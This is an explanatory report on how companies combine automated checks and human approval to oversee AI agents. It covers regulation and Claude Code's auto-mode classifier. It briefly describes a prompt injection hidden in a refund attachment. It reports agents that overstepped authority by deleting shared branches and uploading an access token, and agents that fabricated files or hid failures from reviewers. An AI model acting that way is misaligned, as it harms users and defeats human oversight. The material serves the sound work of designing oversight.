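# Automated Checks and Human Escalation in Enterprise AI Risk Management

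## How a company decides whether an AI action goes ahead

Companies increasingly let AI systems act on their behalf, for instance by answering customers' messages or paying bills. A company can have a person approve each action first, or it can have software check each action and approve those that pass, so that people see only the exceptions or a sample afterwards. Choosing between these arrangements, or combining them, is a central problem in enterprise AI risk management, the work of finding and limiting the harm that a company's AI systems could do.

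Most of these systems are agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as software commands, databases or email. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes how an agent works as a loop: it plans a step, acts with a tool, observes the result and repeats. A large language model, an AI that generates text, does the planning. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, and a company can build a pause into that software.

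### A refund from request to payment

A hypothetical online kitchenware retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a $60 blender arrived with a cracked jug and attaches a photo. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, compares the claim with the refund policy and decides to pay. It then calls the payment tool and emails the customer. The retailer can place a check at four points in this process.

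A company can set an AI agent's permissions before the agent receives any customer messages. The agent might be allowed to read orders but not edit them, and the payment tool might send money only to the card that paid for the order, up to the order's price. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs, and enforcing this in the system instead of relying on written instructions. Blocking access to a tool prevents the agent from using it even if the agent ignores an instruction not to.

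An approval gate holds an action until a person or a checker allows it, and the retailer can install one just before the payment. IMDA suggests human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and for any others the user chooses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, gives a formula that sends a case to a person if the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit.

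Suppose the retailer sets the confidence threshold at 90 percent and the cost limit at $100. The agent estimates a 95 percent chance that it is right about the blender, so the $60 refund passes both checks. Whether a person reviews it now depends on whether the retailer puts it on the list of irreversible actions, which is a matter of judgment. IMDA names payments among its examples of irreversible actions, and on that reading every refund goes to a person. If the retailer counts small refunds as losses it can recover or absorb, this one goes ahead without review.

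Staff can review a sample of the week's refunds after they have been paid. The money has gone by then, so a reviewer who finds a mistake mainly helps prevent the next one by changing a rule or adjusting the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this systemic oversight and distinguishes it from real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or change a single output before it does harm.

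The retailer's last option is to reverse the action. It can withdraw store credit issued by mistake, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster, and it cannot unsend an email. The retailer therefore depends more on the earlier checks when an action is harder to undo.

### Who makes the decision

In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must approve, correct or make a decision before it takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop design, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They distinguish the two by whether the process can produce a result without the person. For example, the retailer's supervisor is in the loop if refunds stop when the supervisor goes home, and on the loop if refunds continue.

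Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop designs can be hard to tell apart on a screen. Suppose the retailer holds each refund for an hour. The design is human-in-the-loop if a supervisor must then click to approve the payment, however routine the click, and human-on-the-loop if the payment goes out unless the supervisor vetoes it. When the supervisor is absent, customers wait longer for refunds under the first design, and wrong payments go out under the second.

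The term "human-in-the-loop" is often used loosely. Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists apply it both to a worker who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. A vendor's promise of a human in the loop therefore does not mean that any AI action waits for a person's approval.

Automated trust means that machine checks, not a person, decide whether an AI output or action may proceed. The phrase is not a standard technical term. People still write the rules, choose the thresholds and read the samples. The retailer could also have a supervisor watch a dashboard while an automated checker approves refunds, which would combine automated trust with a human on the loop.

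Escalation means passing a case from an automated system to a person for a decision. If the retailer's checker cannot tell whether the photograph shows real damage, it can hold the payment and place the case in a supervisor's queue. The retailer must also decide what happens when no supervisor is available. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default.

### Four kinds of automated check

An automated checker is a rule, classifier or second AI model that judges another system's output or action. Vendors call some of these checkers "guardian agents". Companies also use automated controls that limit what an action can affect or monitor for patterns, without judging each case.

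Fixed rules and permissions are the simplest checks. For example, a line of code can compare a refund with the order's price and block anything larger. It gives the same result every time, and staff can read it to see why a payment failed. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in the IMDA framework, controls a payroll agent this way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority. However, a rule covers only what its author could state in advance. A limit on refund amounts can't detect that a customer copied a photo of a cracked jug from someone else.

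A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. It contains mistakes even when they go undetected. If the refund agent writes a short program to add up a customer's past claims, the program can run in a sandbox, where an error won't affect anything outside. A sandbox offers little protection for the refund itself, because the payment has to leave the sandbox to take effect.

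Model-based checkers handle questions that fixed rules can't easily settle, such as whether the customer's story fits the photograph. According to IMDA, Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose agent fills in security questionnaires, uses a second model to check whether each draft answer addresses the question and is supported by the evidence. The system ends the run if the answer has not passed within three rounds. Anthropic's Claude Code, in auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex, with Auto-review, use model-based checkers to review a coding agent's actions before they run. Such a checker can misjudge a case, and an attacker can try to mislead it. In a prompt injection, someone tries to divert an AI system from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the system reads. A dishonest customer might hide the words "head office has approved this claim" in an attachment, which could mislead a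 checker that reads it as well as the agent.

Statistical monitoring checks many actions together. Forty refunds to one street in an hour look suspicious as a group, even if each one looks proper. IMDA gives the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median, and suggests alerts for events such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool. The monitor can't raise an alert until a pattern has formed, so some of the refunds will already have gone out.

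Companies combine several automated checks and refer some decisions to a person. For example, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, lets a developer approve a type of command once for a whole project. CodeBuddy's monitoring can still require a person's approval if a later command of that type looks suspicious.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

A check can let a bad action through or stop a good one. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task, in which an observer looks for evidence of a problem and acts when there is enough. The usual measures for such tasks apply to both people and machines. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong items that a reviewer or checker stops, and the miss rate is the share that gets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items stopped.

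Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 refund requests in a week, 20 of which should be refused because the customer is lying or the policy does not allow a refund. The counts below are illustrative.

| | Wrong refunds | Proper refunds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker stops | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Checker allows | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, and the miss rate is 20 percent. The false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5 percent. Because proper refunds are so much more common than improper ones, they still make up about three in four of the 65 stopped refunds. A supervisor who reviews those 65 cases will approve most of them.

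The retailer could make the checker stricter. If the checker then stopped 19 of the wrong refunds and 196 of the proper ones, the catch rate would rise to 95 percent and the false alarm rate to 20 percent. The supervisor would have to review 215 cases instead of 65 to catch three more wrong refunds. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a reviewer who approved every refund would be right 98 percent of the time but catch none of the wrong ones.

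### The ironies of automation

Doubts about human monitors are older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft in which a machine ran the process and a person stood by in case of trouble. She argued that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can, but they leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

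People are poorly suited to both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Skills fade without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be clumsy when taking over, when the situation is unusual and requires more skill than normal. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state, and on manual plants they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

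Bainbridge's deepest objection was that a company installs the computer because it decides better than the operator, then has the operator check its decisions. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". She recommended that operators practise regularly, at the controls or on simulators, and that a reliable automatic response handle failures too fast for anyone to manage. Her points about lost practice and the difficulty of checking a faster decision-maker also apply to a refund desk. The half-hour figure does not transfer directly, because a supervisor with a full queue is not watching a display on which little happens.

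Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The retailer's supervisor opens a case and sees the agent's recommendation to pay before looking at the photograph. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related effect called anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The agent's good record makes the bias worse. After 300 sound recommendations, the supervisor has reason to trust the next one, and Bainbridge had already observed that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

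Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many repeated approval requests. Unlike automation bias, which can affect the first case a reviewer sees, fatigue builds with the number of cases. Mitchell and colleagues describe users of agents who approve prompt after prompt to keep the work moving and stop paying close attention to what they approve. To detect fatigue, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. Neither figure is conclusive by itself, since a high approval rate may mean that the reviewer is tired or that the agent is performing well.

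### What agents changed

With older AI systems, a person typically had one output to check, such as a prediction or a credit score, but an agent produces a chain of actions. The blender refund involved reading an order, applying a policy, making a payment and sending an email, and a mistake at the start would have affected every later step. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents generate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. They add that testing before release cannot make up for this, because nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take.

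If a larger retailer handled 3,000 refunds a day and a reviewer spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take 100 hours a day, or full-time work for about a dozen people. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. Agents' speed makes human review expensive, but it also makes errors more harmful, because an agent that misreads the policy can repeat its mistake hundreds of times before anyone opens a report. A payment or deletion may be impossible to reverse.

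### Three positions

Defenders of human approval want a person to authorise every consequential action, because a person can notice problems the rules don't cover and can be held accountable for the result. Defenders of automated trust doubt that a tired reviewer adds much protection. They would let machine checks authorise nearly everything and have people set limits and audit samples.

A mixed design falls between them. It decides who reviews a case using a risk score, which estimates how likely the case is to cause harm. Dayos, a business software company described in the IMDA framework, similarly sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is realistic. An agent handles the 60 percent that are minor and reversible, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer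 must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, likewise describes autonomy as a setting that a company can adjust for each task and tool.

Much of the disagreement depends on factual questions. Human approval is expensive, and whether it provides real protection or just delay depends on whether reviewers catch most of the errors they see. Automated checkers need the same scrutiny, including whether they miss cases that a person would have caught. The mixed design works only if the risk score sends the right cases to people, and few enough of them that reviewers stay alert. It is also unclear how far companies' choices about what agents may do and which checking tools to buy support any of the three positions.

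## The case for requiring a person's approval

A company may want a person to approve an AI system's actions even if people are no more accurate than machines on routine cases. A person may know things the system doesn't, can question the goal as well as the next step, and can be held responsible for the result. Anyone harmed by the decision also has someone to appeal to. The law supports several of these aims, but it seldom requires a person to approve each action.

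### What a person can add

At the online retailer, a warehouse worker drops a pallet of blenders and the staff ship them anyway. When forty customers complain of cracked jugs, a supervisor who has heard about the accident will understand why. If nobody recorded the accident in the order system, the agent and its automated checker have only a suspicious run of similar claims as evidence. The retailer could add this information to the system, but somebody would first have to realise that it mattered.

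A person can also object to the task itself. If the retailer instructs its agent to reduce the cost of refunds, the agent might steer customers towards store credit when they are entitled to their money back. A checker that compares each message with the instruction will find nothing wrong, but a supervisor who reads a few messages may conclude that the instruction was a mistake.

These advantages depend on who the person is and what the decision involves. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance and consulting group Marsh McLennan recommend considering a human in the loop for decisions with financial, legal or health consequences, such as approving a reimbursement. They would not assign one to a chatbot that helps people find a form, because its mistakes are easy to correct. For refunds, they suggest experienced customer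 service staff with the authority to intervene, and for screening job applications, people with recruiting experience. They warn that a reviewer without clear principles to apply may only replace the machine's bias with a person's.

Human approval can also make it clearer who is responsible. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites that case alongside *Mobley v Workday*, in which a US court allowed a claim that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as an employer's agent. A company therefore can't count on avoiding liability by blaming its software, whether or not an employee approved the action, but an approval record shows who inside the company made the decision. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical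 protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for the action.

A customer whose claim the agent refuses may want to explain the circumstances to someone who can change the decision. The retailer can offer that without reviewing every refusal in advance, since a supervisor can overturn a wrong one the next day. The argument for approval beforehand is strongest for actions that cause immediate or permanent harm, such as emailing one customer's medical details to another, because an appeal afterwards helps much less.

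### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI embedded in products under EU safety legislation and, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The retailer's refund agent probably would not count as high-risk, but a tool that ranked the retailer's job applicants would.

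Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 2 says this oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, which develops the system, can build these measures in or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

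The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Example for a tool that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the tool handles foreign qualifications poorly, and notice if it ranks all such applicants low |
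| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Read some applications before looking at the ranking |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a probability or a percentile |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview an applicant whom the tool ranked last |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Halt the ranking after a faulty update |

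A recruiter could have all of these abilities while the tool rejected most applicants without anyone looking at their applications. Article 14 alone would not clearly forbid this, although data protection law might. The power to reverse an output implies that some outputs will take effect before anyone objects.

The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. No other part of Article 14 requires a person's approval before the deployer acts. Since legislators wrote an explicit requirement for biometric matches, it is hard to read a general one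 into the rest of the article.

An approval gate does not prove that oversight is effective. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to document the override but not what the clinician saw on screen or which version of the model made the recommendation. A company that wants evidence of real oversight would need to save that information when the decision is made.

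### The duties of companies that use high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A recruiter who has thirty seconds for each applicant, or whose manager discourages disagreement with the tool, arguably lacks that support or authority. The article otherwise lets deployers organise the work as they choose.

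Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, which gives a rejected applicant some basis for a complaint. Like most of Article 14, these duties require deployers to be able to notice problems and respond, but do not require a person to approve every decision.

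Neither article's duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators said that delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They separated these amendments from wider changes to digital law so that the new dates would take effect before the old deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

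The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that installs a ranking tool in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore never have to meet these duties for that tool. The amendments also weakened a general rule that companies must ensure their staff understand AI. Companies must now only take measures to support that understanding.

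### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies and comes closer to requiring a person's decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan can qualify, but refusing a $60 refund probably does not.

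A company may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In these cases the company can automate the initial decision and involve a human reviewer only if the affected person asks.

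In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how much a person must contribute to a decision. The case concerned a score, produced by the German credit agency SCHUFA, that estimated how likely someone was to meet future payments. SCHUFA did not decide whether to grant the loan. A bank employee did, so it looked as if a person had made the decision.

The court held that SCHUFA's scoring is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, as Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to the law firm Bristows in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* The German court still had to decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*,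 it had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal and, if so, whether an exception applied and SCHUFA had met its conditions.

The judgment makes automation bias a legal problem as well as a practical one. If a bank clerk handles 200 applications a day and follows the score every time, the clerk's signature may not take the process outside Article 22. A clerk who examines an applicant's income, asks for missing documents and sometimes departs from the score is more likely to count as making the decision.

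The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, because the text appeared to drop the change. On 21 October, the Council announced a common position on the wider GDPR amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position is the starting point for talks with the European Parliament (Lexie White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

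### Rules in the United Kingdom and the United States

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that version's Article 22 with more permissive rules. Companies may automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a token signature does not count as human involvement.

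The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some rules require human involvement in particular decisions. California bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, discusses a Washington State law on government use of facial recognition. If an agency uses the technology in decisions with legal effects, trained people with the authority to change those decisions must be able to review them. Green also discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score as long as the score did not determine the sentence.

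These rules require prior approval only for a few serious decisions, such as acting on a biometric match or denying medical care. More often, they require someone who can intervene or reconsider. Blycha and colleagues derive a similar standard from directors' duties, arguing that a responsible director could not authorise an unpredictable agent without measures that limit its authority and allow the company to revoke that authority.

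### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green doubts that requirements for human oversight protect people. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that they give reviewers tasks that, according to the evidence, people cannot do. He understands why legislators want human discretion, since a person can adapt a general rule to someone's circumstances. But in his view, a rule that relies on an ability people lack does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt.

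A benefits agency might buy software that flags claimants for fraud. Critics say it makes too many mistakes, and the agency replies that a caseworker will check every flag. But the caseworkers have long queues and cannot see how the software reached its results, so they confirm most of the flags. When innocent people lose their benefits, the vendor can say the software only gave advice, and the agency can say a caseworker made the final decision. The caseworker takes the blame, although other people chose the software and set the workload.

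The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises a similar criticism that Green made to the *Financial Times* about the algorithm that runs Google's Gmail spam protection. He said that the human overseers review many cases on a tight schedule, and that people may not be good at deciding whether to ban an account.

He proposes making the institution, rather than the individual reviewer, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. The agency would therefore bear the burden of proof before anyone is harmed.

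A company could adopt the first stage fairly easily. The retailer could test how many wrong refunds supervisors catch at a realistic workload before relying on them. The second stage has no obvious counterpart in a private company. A board or regulator could review the evidence, but customers and job applicants would have no vote.

Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's argument counts against careless oversight, not all oversight. Article 26, for instance, requires reviewers to have the competence, authority and support that his caseworkers lack. That answers part of the objection about blame, but requiring capable reviewers does not show that they catch errors, which experiments would have to test.

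Mitchell and colleagues cite Green's work and agree that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. But they argue that agents need supervision while they run, because neither testing beforehand nor checking finished outputs will reliably catch their errors. Green's process could stop a company from deploying a bad refund agent, but even a good agent could make an unexpected payment once it is running. A company could do both, requiring evidence before deployment and supervising the agent afterwards.

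### How overseeing agents can erode oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi defend human oversight but think current systems undermine it. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe a process that begins with an overloaded user and may end up affecting how developers train the agent.

The user of an agent usually has two jobs at once. A programmer, for example, wants the agent to finish some code but must also judge whether each step is safe. To judge well, the programmer has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee the effects of the next command. The information needed for this is scattered across long reasoning text, tool calls and messages between components.

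People take shortcuts when they review. Mitchell and colleagues draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, habitual thinking from slow, deliberate analysis. Routine approvals encourage fast thinking, and people don't easily switch to slow analysis in the middle of a task. The paper cites a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time but fail in the cases where a reviewer is most needed.

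Over time, the user's skills fade, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators, because someone who no longer does the work gets less practice at looking for evidence or comparing explanations. Newcomers may never acquire these skills. At the retailer, a supervisor who once decided every refund would know what a genuine crack looks like, but someone hired to approve the agent's recommendations might not. Experts are at risk too, especially when they work slightly outside their field, such as a programmer using an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

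Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems or to measure their success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans, even if no developer intends it, and these make the next reviewer's job harder. An agent that can predict what people won't inspect could also hide its failures there. In some studies, agents have fabricated files or substituted other sources for ones they could not reach.

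The evidence is stronger for some links in this chain than for others. The paper reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiment. The research on shortcuts is the most direct, because some of it observed developers supervising coding agents. Evidence of lasting skill loss comes largely from other kinds of AI use. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about whether a refund supervisor will miss more fraud after two years. The paper calls the training loop "potential".

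### What developers and companies could change

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build support for the overseer into the agent's software, much of it as deliberate friction. The software could ask reviewers to record their own decision before showing the agent's recommendation, which prevents anchoring, or let them choose whether and when to see it. At important moments, it could prompt reviewers to state the assumption behind an approval. For a consequential action, it could require explicit verification or offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

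They also want developers to use the reviewer's attention carefully. Developers can specify which actions an agent may take without approval and have software check properties that need no judgment. The agent can complete a logical unit of work before presenting it for review. A supervisor could then review the policy decision, the payment and the draft email for one refund together instead of approving three separate prompts.

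Other proposals would measure the quality of oversight. IMDA suggests tracking review times and rejection rates, and the software could also record whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. A company could also plant known errors, called canaries, in the agent's work. If the retailer planted 20 bad refunds and a supervisor stopped 14, the supervisor's estimated catch rate would be 70 percent. With only 20 canaries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. Even this rough estimate is more direct evidence than an approval rate, because the retailer knows that every planted refund is wrong.

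The paper acknowledges that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a manager could reuse the data to judge staff performance. The monitoring may also stop working once people know what the company measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that review time is tracked can leave a case open for a minute without reading it.

For the companies that deploy agents, the proposals concern people and schedules:

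- **Training.** Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, learn what kinds of errors to expect, and practise noticing when their own attention is flagging.
- **Workload.** The company enforces breaks, rotates staff between assisted and unassisted work, and divides long or high-stakes supervision into shifts.
- **Roles.** Reviewers know the subject, do not benefit personally from approving the output, and have no productivity target that punishes careful checking.

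At the retailer, this could mean that each supervisor decides some refunds from scratch every week. It would also mean ending any bonus for clearing the queue quickly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, partly because breaks, rotations and canaries keep working when a reviewer's judgment has already declined. Research supports many of these measures, but the paper does not test the combination on people supervising agents.

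The measures also take time. For the larger retailer with 3,000 refunds a day, adding one minute to a two-minute review would raise the work from 100 hours a day to 150, not counting breaks or practice. A company could hardly do that for every refund. The authors also advise saving attention for decisions that need human judgment, so their version of human oversight requires fewer approvals as well as better ones.

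### Objections to the reforms

Some critics think that the cognitive effects are modest and temporary, and that people will learn to work with agents as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is running. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt in time. Their description of the task is persuasive, but their claim about adaptation is a prediction, and the studies they cite do not follow reviewers for long enough to confirm it.

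The authors partly agree with those who think the difficulty calls for better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, and several of their own proposals are such tools. However, they argue that users rarely study explanations in detail, and that an explanation can be wrong or can anchor the reader to the agent's view. A better interface also doesn't help a reviewer who is tired at the end of a six-hour session. Users may resist systems designed to reduce overreliance, though, and the authors acknowledge early evidence that people dislike them.

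The most ambitious objection is that human oversight will become obsolete as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated alignment that good and that current rules still require oversight. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because a system flexible enough to serve many users will face conflicting needs. Developers who rely on users' ratings to improve alignment may reward the fluent, agreeable output that makes people less careful. Mitchell and colleagues would accept approvals as training data only if someone audited them against an independent measure of how well people oversee the system. This reply is weaker against a company that does not train its agent on approvals and can show that an automated checker catches more errors than its staff do.

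## The case for letting automated checks approve

Companies that sell AI coding agents say they have evidence of this kind. Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April. Both companies compare these checkers with the review that users actually do, which they say is often hasty and sometimes switched off. They don't argue that the checkers are better than a careful expert. Both companies profit when customers use their agents more, and most of the figures come from their own records.

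### How users respond to frequent prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that the figure had risen to 97 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they read plans more carefully than single prompts.

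These high approval rates may simply mean that the agent is performing well. A user may also reject a plan over a design preference, which has little to do with safety.

By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Sixty-two percent of users had either turned on a mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

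OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Codex normally works in a sandbox and asks before doing anything outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that some users get frustrated and switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox. A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command that began with "python". Others approve commands without understanding what those commands will do. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak cite approval fatigue as a reason for adding a similar checker to the coding tool Cursor.

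If these accounts are right, a strict approval gate that users sometimes turn off can protect less than a weaker check that stays on. Suppose, for illustration, that attentive reviewers stop 90 percent of the dangerous commands they review, but a quarter of sessions run without approval prompts. If all sessions are equally risky, the reviewers stop about 68 percent of dangerous commands overall. An automated checker that stops 80 percent and runs in every session would do better. This result depends on users leaving the checker on, which they are more likely to do if it rarely interrupts them.

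An employer could instead forbid the bypass. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, explains how administrators can block it for a whole organisation. Blocking it would bring the prompts back in those sessions, but users could still approve them without reading them.

Anthropic says its tests favour the checker, including a study in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. It also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier tasks.

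### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' mistakes. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a software project, from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls these agents overeager because they pursued the user's goal but did more than the user had authorised. It tuned auto mode mainly to stop overeager actions and honest mistakes, but blocking an action also works when a prompt injection or a model's own goal caused it.

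Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Typical actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading files, searching code, and commands that the user's narrow rules allow | The action runs without review |
| 2 | Creating or editing files inside the project folder | The action runs without review, and developers can inspect the change later in the project's version history |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, external tools, and file changes outside the project folder | A model-based checker, which Anthropic calls the classifier, allows or blocks the action |

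When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing any Python command, because otherwise the commands most able to do damage would never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one allowing a particular test command, stay in force.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those that match a pattern and prepares a command to delete them. The command belongs to the third tier, so it goes through up to two stages of checking:

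1. The classifier gives a quick yes or no without explaining its reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. Most actions pass at this point and run.
2. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. This stage clears most of the false alarms, but it also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first stage had stopped.

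Anthropic designed the classifier to block this deletion. The request was vague, the deletion would be hard to reverse, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Under its instructions, the classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to act.

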